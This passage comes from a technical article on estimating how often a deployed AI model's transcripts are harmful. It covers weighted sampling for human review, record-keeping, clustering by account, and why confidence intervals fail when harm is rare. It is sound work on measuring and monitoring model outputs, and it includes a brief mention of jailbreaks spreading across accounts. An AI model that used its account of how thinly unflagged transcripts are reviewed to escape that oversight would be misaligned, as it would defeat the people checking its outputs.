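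If the software independently draws a second batch after the change, the analyst can combine each transcript's two chances of review, as when pooling a uniform sample with the prioritised review. If labels from the first batch influenced the new scores, the second batch's chances depend on which transcripts were reviewed first and how they were labelled, and the analyst needs the sequential view's estimator.

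Suppose reviewers read every transcript that users report. If the log marks these transcripts, the analyst can give them a review probability of 1 and leave the others with their random chance. Without the mark, the estimate can be far too high. For example, ten harmful unflagged transcripts that users reported should add 10 to the estimated total, but they would add 9,900 at the ordinary weight of 990 for unflagged transcripts.

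Software may remove repeated texts after selection. If five flagged transcripts have identical text and each has an independent 10% chance of selection, the chance that reviewers see the text is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. If they see it and judge it harmful, it should count as 5/0.41, or about 12 transcripts. An analyst who doesn't know about the other copies would count it as 10, and the estimate would average 4.1 over repeated selections instead of 5. The analyst can calculate the right figure if the log records the number of copies and their chances of selection. Removing duplicates before selection and storing the number of copies is simpler.

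**Unfinished queues.** Suppose the software selects 1,000 transcripts from each group but reviewers finish only 1,700 of the 2,000. If they read in random order and stopped because time ran out, each transcript's chance of review is 85% of what was planned. If they read from highest risk score to lowest, the 300 they missed have the lowest scores. An analyst can then tell from the log that these transcripts had almost no chance of review, but can't recover the missing labels from it.

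Slow labels cause a similar problem. If suspected harm goes to a specialist and takes a week longer to label, a report written before those labels arrive will contain too high a share of harmless labels. Agarwal and colleagues' system waits the same fixed time for every result and then fills in a default value, such as zero, for any that are missing. A harm review should use the fixed wait but not the default, because recording late labels as harmless would make the estimated harm rate too low.

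**Reviewers' judgement.** A log can't show how likely a reviewer was to follow a hunch, but it can distinguish the reviewer's choices from the software's. Agarwal and colleagues report that editors of the MSN news site sometimes locked a story in place, overriding the software, and that typical systems recorded only the editors' choice, so the stored probability was for a story that readers never saw. If a reviewer swaps a selected transcript for a more interesting one, the log needs to record both.

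If users' privacy settings keep some transcripts from reviewers, those transcripts have a known but zero chance of review. Suppose they make up 5% of the log. Without assumptions about how often they are harmful, the rate for the whole log could be up to 5 percentage points higher than the rate for the readable part. If they are assumed to be harmful at most three times as often as the rest, the overall rate is at most 1.1 times the readable part's rate. Alternatively, the developer can report a rate for readable transcripts only, as OpenAI did for its deployment forecasts.

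### Rerunning the selection to estimate the chances

Sometimes the developer knows the selection rule exactly but can't work out the probabilities it produces. Fattorini (2006), in *Applying the Horvitz-Thompson criterion in complex designs*, proposed running the rule many more times on a computer and counting how often it selects each unit. If a transcript appears in X of M simulated selections, its estimated probability is

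p = (X + 1)/(M + 1).

Adding 1 prevents division by zero. It doesn't repair strict review, because a transcript with no real chance still never reaches a reviewer.

The selections can be simulated without labels, provided that the selection rule doesn't use them. Fattorini states this condition explicitly in *Performing Horvitz-Thompson estimation in spatial sampling*. The condition excludes adaptive review, which uses earlier labels to choose later transcripts.

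The estimate is too low if there are too few runs. With M runs, a harmful transcript whose true probability of review is π contributes 1 − (1 − π)^(M+1) on average, instead of 1. An unflagged transcript with a 0.1% chance of review would lose 37% of its contribution with 1,000 runs, but almost none with 10,000. *Estimating the reciprocal of a binomial proportion* (2020) notes that the bias is often negligible for large probabilities, however few runs there are, but harmful transcripts that the classifier misses have small probabilities.

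Random error takes more runs to reduce. In a million runs, the software would select a given unflagged transcript about 1,000 times, and that count would typically be off by 3%. It would select a given pair of unflagged transcripts only about once, so the estimate of their joint probability would be almost useless. A developer can avoid this problem if the rule treats all unflagged transcripts alike. The probability for each is then the average number of unflagged transcripts selected per run, divided by 990,000, and a few hundred runs may be enough to estimate it. A similar average over pairs gives the joint probability.

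Thompson and Wu (2008), in *Simulation-based randomized systematic PPS sampling under substitution of units*, needed simulation to calculate selection probabilities for a survey of smokers in China because some districts refused to take part and were replaced. The survey selected ten districts in each city, with larger districts more likely to be chosen. In an example with 20 districts, three large ones refused. For one district, a formula that ignored replacements gave a selection probability of 0.889, while simulation gave 0.807. For a smaller district, the figures were 0.284 and 0.321. The refusing districts had a probability of zero.

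They also tested the Yates-Grundy variance estimator with simulated joint probabilities, this time without refusals. Its bias was between 1.2% and 2.5% with 100,000 runs and at most 1.1% with a million.

Those populations were small. Thompson and Wu give a formula for how many simulation runs are needed to guarantee, with 98% confidence, that using simulated probabilities changes the estimated total by no more than 1%. It requires 100 million runs when 100 units are left unselected, and would require about a trillion for the invented month. The formula is cautious, and Thompson and Wu expect far fewer runs to be enough in practice.

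The most detailed evidence comes from *A simulation study of the performance of estimators* (Almberg, 2012), a Stockholm University thesis that used two groups of firms from a Swedish business register. One test used simple random samples of 38 firms from 323, for which the exact selection probabilities are known. Replacing these with probabilities simulated over 20 million runs changed the estimated total by an average of 0.011% and the variance estimate by 0.5%. Nominal 95% intervals missed the true total 10.3% of the time with either set of probabilities.

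Halving the error in the simulated probabilities took four times as many runs. Almberg's computer needed 15.5 hours to simulate 60 million runs of an unequal-probability sample of 174 firms from 2,292. Although the simulated probabilities were good, intervals based on them missed the true total in 25.4% of samples, compared with 25.5% for a standard approximation. One firm with unusual employment figures caused most of these misses, and without it the miss rate was just above 6%.

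The rule can also include some events outside the developer's control. *Conditional inference with a complex sampling* (2012) calculates probabilities from only the simulated selections that share some feature with the real one. If staffing varied randomly and reviewers finished 1,700 transcripts, the analyst could use only the simulated selections that also ended at 1,700.

Thompson and Wu stress that simulation needs complete information about the design. If reviewers return transcripts in languages they can't read, the simulation can reproduce this as long as the log records each transcript's language. But it can't reproduce reviewers returning whatever seems tedious, because nobody knows which unread transcripts they would have returned.

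### Fitting a model to reviewers' choices

When reviewers choose transcripts by judgement, an analyst can still fit a model that estimates each transcript's chance of review from features such as risk score, length and topic. This estimate then replaces π_i. The method works only if the model includes everything that influenced both the choice and the harm label, and if every kind of transcript had some chance of review.

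Suppose reviewers pick 1,000 unflagged transcripts after glancing at their opening lines, which makes them ten times as likely to pick a harmful one. A model that uses only the risk flag assigns every unflagged transcript a review chance of about 0.1%. Reviewers find two harmful transcripts on average, and each represents 990 transcripts in the estimate, so the estimated number of harmful unflagged transcripts is about 1,980 when the true number is 198. Checking the model's fit would not reveal the error, because the model predicts the number of unflagged reads perfectly. The confidence interval would not account for the error either, because a variance formula would treat the predicted chances as if the software had used them to select transcripts.

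### Very small chances

A developer can turn strict review into randomised review by reserving some reads for a random sample of unflagged transcripts. Every transcript then has a positive chance of review, but a tiny chance isn't much better than none. The table shows 2,000 reads divided between random samples of flagged and unflagged transcripts in the invented month.

| Unflagged reads | Weight of a harmful unflagged transcript | Chance of finding at least one | Standard error (percentage points) |
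|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | — | 0% | 0.004 |
| 20 | 49,500 | 0.4% | 0.313 |
| 200 | 4,950 | 4% | 0.099 |
| 1,000 | 990 | 18% | 0.045 |
| 1,700 | 582 | 29% | 0.036 |

When reviewers read 20 unflagged transcripts, the estimate is unbiased, but it is close to 0.05% in 99.6% of reviews and about 5% in the rest. The first row has the smallest standard error only because that error measures variation around the wrong rate.

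Li, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Counterfactual Estimation and Optimization of Click Metrics for Search Engines*, recommend a minimum selection probability for this reason. In their experiment on a search engine's spelling corrections, each alternative correction had between a 10% and 90% chance of being tried. MSN's software chose a story completely at random a third of the time. A harm review of a million transcripts can't give every transcript so high a chance of being read, but it can devote a substantial share of its reads to unflagged transcripts.

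Where the selection has already happened, an analyst can raise the smallest probabilities in the calculation. This makes the estimate too low on average but reduces its variance. *Improved Horvitz-Thompson estimator in survey sampling* develops the idea by replacing every probability below a threshold c with c itself. The bias in the estimated total is

Σ (π_i/c − 1)y_i,

summed over transcripts with π_i below c.

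Suppose that in the invented month, with 1,000 reads for each group, the analyst weights unflagged transcripts as if their chance of review were 0.5% instead of about 0.1%. Each harmful unflagged transcript that is reviewed then counts as 200 instead of 990. The standard error falls from 447 transcripts to 111, but the estimate averages 540, which is 158 too low. The typical error, which combines the standard error and this bias, falls from 447 to 193.

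Ignoring unflagged harm completely gives a typical error of 208, so most of that improvement comes from discarding the harm that is hardest to measure. If unflagged harm doubled from 198 to 396 transcripts, the adjusted estimate would rise by only 40 on average. A confidence interval around this estimate would need to allow for its bias. The article gives an unbiased estimate of the squared error, but computing it means dividing by the original small probabilities, which brings back much of the noise.

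The article itself restricts the threshold c much less. If K transcripts have probabilities at or below c in the ranking, c can't exceed 1/(K + 1). In the invented month, the estimate would stay the same under this rule, because all 990,000 unflagged transcripts have the same probability and any permitted threshold equals that probability.

### Records and checks

The record has to let someone else rebuild the selection. For a harm review, it would contain:

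- a fixed list of the transcripts in the period, with the number excluded and the reason
- each transcript's risk score and selection probability at the time of the draw, stored as values and not as links to a live database
- the version of the selection software, its settings and the seed (the starting number) for its random number generator
- how each transcript entered the queue, such as a random draw, a user report or a reviewer's choice
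- what happened to each selected transcript, including skips, swaps, deletions and late labels.

*Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) recommends logging the probability of each choice and suggests also logging the time and the full set of probabilities, which helps to find faults. Small probabilities need the most care. Recording 0.05% instead of 0.1% doubles a transcript's weight, while the same error of 0.05 percentage points on a probability of 10% changes the weight by about 0.5%.

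The best check on the software is to rerun it with the stored seed and confirm that it selects the same transcripts. A match shows that the record agrees with the program, but the program could still select transcripts with the wrong probabilities. Running it with thousands of new seeds and comparing the selection frequencies with the stated probabilities tests for this error.

Li and colleagues describe two simpler tests for their search data. The first compares the number of transcripts selected with the number expected from the stated probabilities. If 10% of unflagged transcripts are in Spanish, about 100 of the 1,000 unflagged transcripts reviewed should be in Spanish, give or take 20. Finding only 60 would suggest that something is keeping Spanish transcripts out of review.

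For the second test, the analyst assigns 1/π_i to each selected transcript and 1/(1 − π_i) to each of the others, then averages these values over all transcripts. The average should be 2. If unflagged transcripts had half their stated chance of selection, the average among them would be about 1.5. If each transcript is selected independently, chance alone would rarely move that average by more than about 0.06.

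Li and colleagues warn that such tests catch only some errors. If reviewers skipped half of the harmful transcripts without reporting it, about 25 of 2,000 labels would be missing, and neither test would be likely to detect the gap. The analyst therefore also has to match the software's list against the finished labels, transcript by transcript. Just five missing labels on unflagged transcripts could raise the estimated total by as much as 4,950, or the harm rate by about 0.5 percentage points.

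## How pairs of transcripts come to be selected together

Which transcripts reviewers tend to select together affects how much the estimated harm rate varies from one selection to the next. The survey-sampling view accounts for this with joint inclusion probabilities. The other four views use selection methods that don't require calculating these probabilities for each pair.

With harm labels, only pairs of harmful transcripts affect the double sum in the variance formula. Each ordered pair contributes

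π_ij/(π_iπ_j) − 1.

This quantity is zero if the two selections are independent. Its minimum is −1, when reviewers never read the two transcripts together. If reviewers always read both or neither, it is 1/π − 1, where π is the inclusion probability of each transcript. For two unflagged transcripts in the invented month, with 1,000 reviews per group, it would be 989. Dependence can therefore raise the variance far more than it can lower it.

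### Competition for a fixed budget

Fixing the number of reviews makes most pairs slightly less likely to be selected together than if each transcript were selected independently. With 1,000 reviews for 990,000 unflagged transcripts, each ordered pair of harmful ones contributes about −0.001 to the variance. The 198 harmful transcripts form 39,006 such pairs, so this effect lowers the variance by only about 39, out of roughly 200,000.

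Ignoring this kind of dependence makes the interval very slightly too wide. *Semiparametric Efficient Inference under Non-Informative Complex Survey Designs* (2026) uses a related bound in its proofs. If no pair is more likely to be selected together than it would be under independent selection, the variance of a weighted average of nonnegative values is at most their mean square divided by N.

### Reading whole accounts

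Reviewers who pull every transcript from a suspicious account create the opposite kind of dependence. Suppose one account has ten harmful transcripts, and reviewers read all ten with probability 0.1 and none otherwise. The account adds 10/0.1 = 100 to the estimated total when they read it and zero when they don't. The average is 10, as it should be, and the variance is

0.1 × 100² − 10² = 900.

The independence formula gives a variance of 10 × 0.9/0.1 = 90. It omits the 90 ordered pairs, each of which adds 0.1/0.01 − 1 = 9, for a total of 810. The correct variance is therefore 900, and the formula's standard error is too small by a factor of √(900/90), or about 3.2.

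The solution is to treat the account as the unit. Aronow and Samii, in *Conservative bias correction for the Horvitz-Thompson variance estimator under non-measurability*, advise first adding up units that always enter the sample together. The account then has a value of 10 and an inclusion probability of 0.1, and its variance is 10² × 0.9/0.1 = 900. The same method works for a conversation logged as several transcripts. It also helps with the Yates-Grundy estimator, which needs a fixed sample size. If the software selects 200 whole accounts, the sample size is fixed at 200 accounts even though the number of transcripts varies with account size.

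Suppose that in the invented month, the 198 harmful unflagged transcripts come from 66 accounts with three each, while each harmful flagged transcript comes from a different account. If the software selects whole accounts independently, with the same chances of 0.1% and 10% as before, the standard error of the estimated total rises from about 447 transcripts to 769. The independence formula would still give about 447.

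Very large accounts cause a further problem. *Estimating Average Causal Effects Under General Interference* (Aronow and Samii, 2013) proves that intervals based on the normal distribution are valid in large samples under several conditions. One is that each unit's selection depends on at most a fixed number of others, however large the population grows. When transcripts are selected by account, the size of the largest account determines that number. A business customer with a tenth of all traffic would make this condition hard to meet, so a developer might read a random sample of that customer's transcripts every month instead of randomly selecting or skipping the whole account.

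### Following up a harmful transcript

Many teams would read the rest of an account's transcripts only after finding a harmful one. Such adaptive review usually makes inclusion probabilities impossible to calculate, but here the analyst can calculate the ones that matter because reading the whole account reveals all the labels needed.

Suppose an account has three harmful unflagged transcripts, and the software gives each an independent 0.101% chance of initial selection. If it picks any of them, reviewers read all three. Each transcript therefore has an inclusion probability of 1 − (1 − 0.00101)³, or about 0.303%, and should count as about 330 harmful transcripts instead of 990. An analyst who kept the weight of 990 would overestimate this account's harm threefold on average.

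With the right weights, following up barely changes precision. The account contributes about 2,964 to the variance, compared with 2,967 if reviewers had read only the initial selection. The team catches three harmful transcripts whenever it would have caught one, but it has to read the rest of the account. The calculation assumes that reviewers read the entire account every time, and it doesn't cover follow-ups that spread to other accounts.

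### Selecting accounts, then transcripts

A team can also select accounts first and then read only some of each account's transcripts. If the software selects account a with probability π_a and reviewers read m of its M transcripts at random, each transcript has an inclusion probability of π_a × m/M. For two transcripts in the same account,

π_ij = π_a × m(m − 1)/[M(M − 1)].

If the software selects accounts independently, the joint probability for two transcripts in different accounts is the product of their individual probabilities. *Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread* (2026) analyses an experiment in a similar way, using the same joint probability for every pair within a cluster and the product of the individual probabilities for pairs in different clusters.

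The table applies this to the account with ten harmful transcripts, assuming it has no other transcripts. In every row, each transcript has a 10% chance of review, so reviewers read one transcript from the account on average.

| Chance of selecting the account | Transcripts read if selected | Joint probability | True variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.1 | 900 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 0.044 | 400 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.011 | 100 |
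| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Spreading the same effort over more accounts lowers the variance because transcripts from one account tend to have similar labels. Whole-account review may still be worthwhile if reviewers need context to judge a transcript, or if the team's main aim is to ban abusive users.

Real accounts usually contain some harmless transcripts, so the choice of transcripts within the account adds variance of its own. The survey documentation for the statistical package Stata treats two-stage designs separately from single-stage ones for this reason. The analyst first estimates each selected account's number of harmful transcripts, T̂_a, as M times the share of harmful transcripts among those read. If the software selects accounts independently, an unbiased variance estimate is

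v = Σ T̂_a²(1 − π_a)/π_a² + Σ v_a/π_a,

where both sums cover the selected accounts and v_a is the usual simple-random-sample variance estimate for T̂_a. Reviewers must read at least two transcripts per account, or all of them, to calculate v_a.

If only five of the ten transcripts are harmful, selecting the account with probability 0.2 and reading half of its transcripts gives a true variance of 113.9. The choice of account contributes 100 of this, and the choice of transcripts contributes 13.9. Omitting the second sum from v would make the estimate only about 2% too low on average, because T̂_a already varies with the transcripts read.

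### Pairs that reviewers can never read together

In the last row of the table, reviewers always read exactly one transcript from the account, so no two of its transcripts are selected together. The estimated total is always 10, so its true variance is zero, but the Horvitz-Thompson variance estimate is always 90.

A small change to the original four-transcript design shows the general problem. The software now never selects C and D together. It selects A and B with probability 0.60 and each of the other four pairs with probability 0.10. The individual probabilities are still 0.8, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2, and A and C are still the harmful transcripts. The true variance is

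0.25 + 4 + 2 × (0.10 − 0.16)/0.16 = 3.5.

The Yates-Grundy form of the true variance also adds up to 3.5, of which the pair C and D contributes 0.04 × 5² = 1. Reviewers never see C and D together, so the estimator never includes their term and averages 2.5, which is 29% too low.

The Horvitz-Thompson variance estimator averages 3.5 in this example. Aronow and Samii show that with some zero joint probabilities, its average is V + A, where A is the sum of y_i·y_j over all ordered pairs that can't appear together. For harm labels, A is the number of such pairs in which both transcripts are harmful. Here D is harmless, so A is zero. If D were harmful too, the true variance V would be 4.75. The Horvitz-Thompson estimator would then average 6.75, and the Yates-Grundy estimator would be right on average.

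The two estimators therefore err in opposite directions. With a fixed number of reviews, the average of the Yates-Grundy estimator can't be above the true variance, because the terms it leaves out are squares multiplied by positive numbers. The average of the Horvitz-Thompson estimator can't be below the true variance as long as no label is negative. Horvitz-Thompson is therefore the better choice for a cautious interval.

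### A conservative correction

A can be negative if the analyst uses a difference estimator, because the prediction errors y_i − f_i can have either sign. To allow for this, Aronow and Samii add a correction to the Horvitz-Thompson estimator:

v_C = v_HT + ΣΣ [I_i·y_i²/(2π_i) + I_j·y_j²/(2π_j)],

where the double sum covers every ordered pair in the log with a zero joint probability. It relies on the fact that y_i²/2 + y_j²/2 is never smaller than the size of y_i·y_j. The corrected estimator is therefore never too low on average, whatever the data.

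The correction adds z_i·y_i²/π_i for each reviewed transcript i, where z_i is the number of transcripts that reviewers could never read together with i. In the four-transcript log, z is 1 for C and D and 0 for A and B. Reviewers read C 20% of the time, and the correction adds 1/0.2 = 5 whenever they do, so the corrected estimate averages 4.5. This is 29% too high, whereas the uncorrected Horvitz-Thompson estimate was right on average.

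Now suppose a model predicts 0.5 for both C and D. Their prediction errors are 0.5 and −0.5, and the uncorrected estimate is 0.5 too low on average. The correction adds 0.25/0.2 = 1.25 whenever reviewers read C or D. This averages 0.5, so it exactly removes the bias. In general, the corrected estimator is unbiased when the two values in every unseen pair have the same size and opposite signs.

Aronow and Samii recommend their variance estimators when few pairs have zero probability of being selected together, and warn that the estimators could otherwise be "wildly over-conservative". *Optimized variance estimation under interference and complex experimental designs* (2021) reports simulated experiments in which the Aronow-Samii estimates of variance were on average 405% too high with one set of outcomes and 278% too high with another. The resulting intervals always contained the true value.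 Estimators based on optimised bounds were less biased and more precise, but still conservative.

A developer could easily create many pairs of transcripts that can never be reviewed together by dividing the log too finely. Suppose the software sorts the 990,000 unflagged transcripts into 1,000 topics of equal size and picks one from each. Every transcript has a known, positive chance of review and the number of reviews is fixed, yet the Yates-Grundy variance estimate is always zero. Transcripts from different topics are selected independently, so those pairs contribute zero, and pairs from the same topic never enter the estimate because reviewers see only one transcript per topic.

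The uncorrected Horvitz-Thompson estimator works well here. It averages about 195,800, which is almost exactly the true variance if harm is spread thinly across topics. Even if all 198 harmful transcripts were in one topic, the true variance would be about 156,800, so the estimate would be only 25% too high. The correction would add 195,800 on average for no benefit. Survey statisticians often merge neighbouring groups after sampling and treat the transcripts drawn from each merged group as a simple random sample, but that can also be biased. It is better to use 500 topics from the start and read two transcripts from each, which makes every joint probability positive.

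### Every k-th transcript from a sorted list

*Systematic sampling* takes every k-th item from a list after a random start. If a developer sorts the invented month's transcripts by risk score and takes every 500th one, only 500 samples are possible, each containing 2,000 transcripts. Each transcript has a 0.2% chance of review. Two transcripts also have a 0.2% chance of being selected together if their positions in the list differ by a multiple of 500, and no chance otherwise. Aronow and Samii note that no general unbiased variance estimator exists for such a design.

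Sorting spreads the sample evenly over the risk scores, which can make the estimate more precise. Rosén says sorting can reduce the variance substantially when the quantity being estimated follows a smooth trend along the list. The gain may be small for rare harm. If the score carries no information beyond the flag, sorting lowers the variance of the estimated total from about 348,000 to about 336,000.

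The order of the list can also cause problems. For example, if the software takes every second transcript from a list of four, reviewers read either the first and third or the second and fourth.

| Harmful transcripts | Possible estimated totals | True variance | Average with-replacement estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First and second | 2 or 2 | 0 | 4 |
| First and third | 4 or 0 | 4 | 0 |

In the second row, harmful transcripts recur at the same interval as the selected ones. Reviewers see either two harmful transcripts or two harmless ones, so the labels within a sample never differ and the with-replacement formula gives zero. Something similar could happen in a log sorted by account and time if an automated script sends the same ten prompts in a loop and one of them always gets a harmful reply. Aronow and Samii found that the with-replacement formula can give values that are far too low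 for lists with strong periodic patterns, and that their own estimators compared well with it on those lists.

For an ordinary list, though, their estimators are of little use. Picking a random start amounts to picking one cluster out of 500, so the Horvitz-Thompson standard error is always almost equal to the estimated total. The correction makes it far larger, adding 499 million to the variance estimate for each harmful transcript in the sample, because each has 998,000 partners that reviewers could never have read with it. The resulting standard error would typically be around 26,000 transcripts, when the true one is about 590. The Yates-Grundy variance estimate, by contrast, is always zero or negative, because any two transcripts that can appear together do so more often than they would if selected independently.

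Rosén points out that the order of a list usually comes from the surveyor's own efforts, not a random process. Any variance estimate for a systematic sample therefore depends partly on an opinion about the list. Shuffling the log first avoids this problem but gives up the benefit of sorting. A compromise is to take several sparser systematic samples, for example every 5,000th transcript from each of ten random starts. Reviewers still read 2,000 transcripts spread across the risk scores, and every pair has a positive chance of being selected together. The variation among the ten estimates gives an unbiased variance estimate for their average. With only ten estimates, the multiplier for a 95% interval should be about 2.26 instead of 1.96.

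### When positive joint probabilities are not enough

Zero joint probabilities make the variance hard to estimate, but they don't necessarily make the estimated harm rate inaccurate. *A note on the consistency of the Narain-Horvitz-Thompson estimator* (2014) gives the example of pivotal sampling, in which units compete two at a time for a place in the sample. Many pairs can never appear together, yet the estimator is *consistent*, meaning it gets closer to the true value as the population and sample grow.

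Conversely, the Horvitz-Thompson estimator can be inconsistent even when all joint probabilities are positive and software can calculate them. Chauvet (2021), in *A cautionary note on the Hanurav-Vijayan sampling algorithm*, proved this for the default method of unequal-probability selection in a procedure of the statistical package SAS. The method selects a fixed number of units and gives each exactly its planned inclusion probability.

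The method's first step causes the problem. The software ranks units by inclusion probability, selects a random number of the highest-ranked units outright, and adjusts the selection chances of the rest. This adjustment raises or lowers the chances of all the low-ranked units by the same factor. The estimator still divides by the original probabilities, so the estimate moves up or down with that factor. A larger sample doesn't necessarily average out this variation.

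In Chauvet's simulations, samples ranged from 400 to 4,000 units and always made up 20% of the population. A sample ten times as large should have about a tenth of the variance, but for one variable the variance fell only from 0.0278 to 0.0194. Variance rose in 17 of 72 comparisons between one sample size and the next.

Consistency also requires the n largest inclusion probabilities, where n is the sample size, to be very close together. When they are ranked, the largest gap between neighbours must shrink faster than 1/N. This is demanding because the average gap is typically of order 1/N. Dividing by the adjusted probabilities instead of the original ones requires a weaker condition, and in the simulations it cut the variance roughly tenfold in almost every case. Chauvet recommends avoiding the method altogether and using Sampford's or Chromy's, which the same SAS procedure offers.

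The problem may not arise in a review that uses only two levels of probability. In the invented month, the 2,000 largest inclusion probabilities all belong to flagged transcripts and all equal 10%, so the first step has no effect. The problem can arise when a developer gives every transcript its own probability based on a continuous risk score. Exact joint probabilities would still give an unbiased variance estimate, though Chauvet calls the calculation cumbersome for large samples. Hájek's approximation could be far too low for such a design.

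### Dependence in harm

Harmful transcripts can also be related without any link between their selections. If someone posts a working jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards) on a forum, hundreds of accounts may use it in the same week. Their transcripts will be harmful for the same reason, so it may seem that the analyst should widen the interval.

Estimating November's harm rate requires no adjustment for related incidents, because the labels in the log are fixed. If all 198 harmful unflagged transcripts came from one jailbreak that 198 people used, the standard error would still be 447, the same as for 198 unrelated incidents, provided the software selected transcripts as before.

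The shared cause matters if the target is the wider population, such as the rate that the same model and users would produce in a typical month. *Bayesian Pairwise Estimation Under Dependent Informative Sampling* separates the unknown model that generates a population from the known design that selects a sample from it. Dependence in harm is part of the population model. The monthly total of harmful transcripts would have a standard deviation of about 26 if they occurred independently, but about 187, or 0.019 percentage points, if they came in bursts of 50, each from a different jailbreak.

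With only 2,000 reviews, selection error is still larger than month-to-month variation. Combining a standard error of 447 with month-to-month variation of 187 gives about 485, so the interval for the wider rate would be 8% longer than the one for November. The difference grows as reviewers read more of the log.

A shared jailbreak can affect November's interval if the transcripts that use it tend to be selected together. For example, software might group transcripts with nearly identical prompts and send whole groups to reviewers. A group of 50 harmful transcripts would then have the same effect as an account with 50 harmful transcripts, and the independence formula would understate its contribution to the variance by a factor of 50.

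## Whether the intervals hold when harm is rare

When harm is rare, the usual 95% interval (the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors) can usually miss the true rate, even if the developer knows every selection probability and handles pairs correctly. An unbiased variance estimate is right on average over many selections, but the developer makes only one selection, and the variance estimate from it is often far too small when harm is rare.

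### Coverage in the invented month

Suppose reviewers read 1,000 random flagged transcripts and 1,000 random unflagged ones, and find F harmful transcripts in the flagged sample and U in the unflagged sample. The estimated total number of harmful transcripts is 10F + 990U.

One unflagged transcript in 5,000 is harmful, so reviewers who read 1,000 of them find 0.2 harmful ones on average. The chance that they find none is (1 − 1/5,000)^1,000, or about 0.82. When that happens, the unflagged group adds nothing to the estimate or to its estimated variance, because all 1,000 labels are "harmless" and their sample variance is zero.

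Only the flagged group is left. If reviewers find the expected 50 harmful transcripts there, its variance estimate is

10,000² × 0.9 × 0.0475/1,000 ≈ 4,280,

which gives a standard error of about 65. The interval for the total is 500 ± 128, or 372 to 628. As a rate, that is 0.037% to 0.063%, which misses the true 0.0698%.

A single harmful unflagged transcript changes the interval greatly, because it adds 990 to the estimated total and about 979,000 to the estimated variance. The table shows the usual interval for each value of U, assuming F is 50.

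| Harmful unflagged transcripts found | Probability | Estimated total | Interval for the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.9% | 500 | 0.037% to 0.063% |
| 1 | 16.4% | 1,490 | −0.045% to 0.343% |
| 2 | 1.6% | 2,480 | −0.026% to 0.522% |

When U is at least 1, the interval is so wide that it almost always contains the true rate. When U is 0, it does so only if reviewers happen to find unusually many harmful flagged transcripts. With F = 56, the upper limit for the total is 695, just short of 698. With F = 57, it is 706. F has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 6.5, so it reaches 57 about 16% of the time. Coverage is therefore

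0.819 × 0.16 + 0.181 ≈ 0.31.

A nominal 95% interval contains the true rate in only 31% of reviews, and nearly all the intervals that miss it are too low. This happens even though the variance estimate is exactly unbiased. The estimate averages to the true variance of 200,000 across reviews, but it is about 2% of that value in most reviews and about five times that value in most of the others.

More accurate joint probabilities wouldn't help, because the Horvitz-Thompson and Yates-Grundy estimators already use the exact values and are identical for this design. A smaller standard error doesn't guarantee better coverage. A uniform sample of 2,000 has a larger standard error than this design (0.059 percentage points against 0.045), but its usual interval covers the true rate about 75% of the time, because it fails mainly when the sample contains no harmful outputs.

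### What the normal approximation needs

The factor of 1.96 comes from the normal distribution. A weighted estimate is close to normal if it adds up many separate finds, each moving it by a small fraction of its standard error. In the invented month, a single unflagged find moves it by 2.2 standard errors.

Each of the 198 harmful unflagged transcripts contributes only about 0.5% of the variance, so no single one dominates it. But reviewers will probably find none of them. A useful check is therefore the number of harmful transcripts reviewers can expect to find in the group that causes most of the uncertainty, which is 0.2 here. If it were 10, the usual interval would cover the true rate about 93% of the time, but reviewers would have to read 50,000 unflagged transcripts.

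The variance estimate also has to be stable, and it shouldn't be low whenever the rate estimate is low. When harm is rare, both estimates depend on the same few harmful transcripts in the sample. A sample that misses the unflagged harm therefore gives a rate estimate that is too low and an interval that is too narrow.

Skalnes and Oberst set out formal conditions for conditional Poisson sampling, under which the estimate becomes normal as the log grows:

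- Reviewers read a roughly constant share of the log.
- Every selection probability stays above some fixed minimum and below some fixed maximum.
- The average fourth power of the labels, or of the prediction errors, stays bounded.
- The variance, suitably scaled, doesn't shrink to zero.

Labels of 0 and 1 always satisfy the third condition. The others describe what happens as a log grows, so a developer can't check them against one month's log, and they don't indicate how large a sample must be. If the estimate only needs to approach the true value, and its distribution need not become normal, a weaker limit on the average squared label can replace the third condition. A review can therefore give a reasonable estimate before its interval is reliable.

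Their test on protein data, where coverage was lowest, had this problem in a mild form. They used AlphaFold predictions to estimate an odds ratio, which compares how common a property is in two groups, and nominal 90% intervals averaged 86.4% coverage. Poisson sampling had similarly low coverage, while simple random samples came close to 90%, which suggests that the unequal weights caused the low coverage, not the fixed sample size. The variance estimates averaged 92% of the true variance. If the point estimates had been normally distributed and the variance estimates stable, that shortfall would have lowered coverage only to about 88.5%, so instability or skewness probably accounts for the rest.

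### Evidence from legal search

*Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) provides the closest precedent for a flagged-first review. In a legal search, a system retrieves some documents, and lawyers sample both the retrieved and unretrieved documents to estimate the system's recall. The retrieved documents correspond to flagged transcripts and the unretrieved ones to unflagged transcripts.

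If the unretrieved sample contains nothing relevant, the usual method gives a recall of 100% with no uncertainty. Webber points out that this gives people who evaluate their own system a perverse incentive to take a small sample. The same incentive would exist with a harm rate. If the developer in the invented month moved 800 reviews from unflagged to flagged transcripts, the usual interval would typically narrow to between 0.041% and 0.059%, while the chance of finding any unflagged harm would fall from 18% to 4%.

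Webber tested nine kinds of interval on simulated collections. In the set that imitated legal searches, between 0.3% and 11.5% of documents were relevant. The usual 95% interval contained the true value 86% of the time on average. A common correction, which adds two relevant and two irrelevant documents to each sample, lowered this to 83% because it overestimated how many relevant documents the search had missed. In the invented month, this correction would add nearly 2,000 nonexistent harmful transcripts to the estimate for the unflagged group.

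These were averages, and coverage was much lower for some collections. Harm in the invented month is also rarer overall, at 0.07% of transcripts against at least 0.3% of documents in the legal set, so coverage well below his average is unsurprising. He notes that exact joint inclusion probabilities don't solve the problem of empty samples, because the analyst still has to use a normal approximation to turn the variance into an interval.

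### Exact limits for each group

An exact interval starts from the probabilities of the possible counts and doesn't need a variance estimate. If a share p of unflagged transcripts were harmful, the chance of finding none in 1,000 reviews would be (1 − p)^1,000. This falls to 5% when p is 0.299%, so the developer can say with 95% confidence that at most about 2,960 unflagged transcripts are harmful. When reviewers find no harm, the upper limit on the harmful share is approximately 3 divided by the number of reviews.

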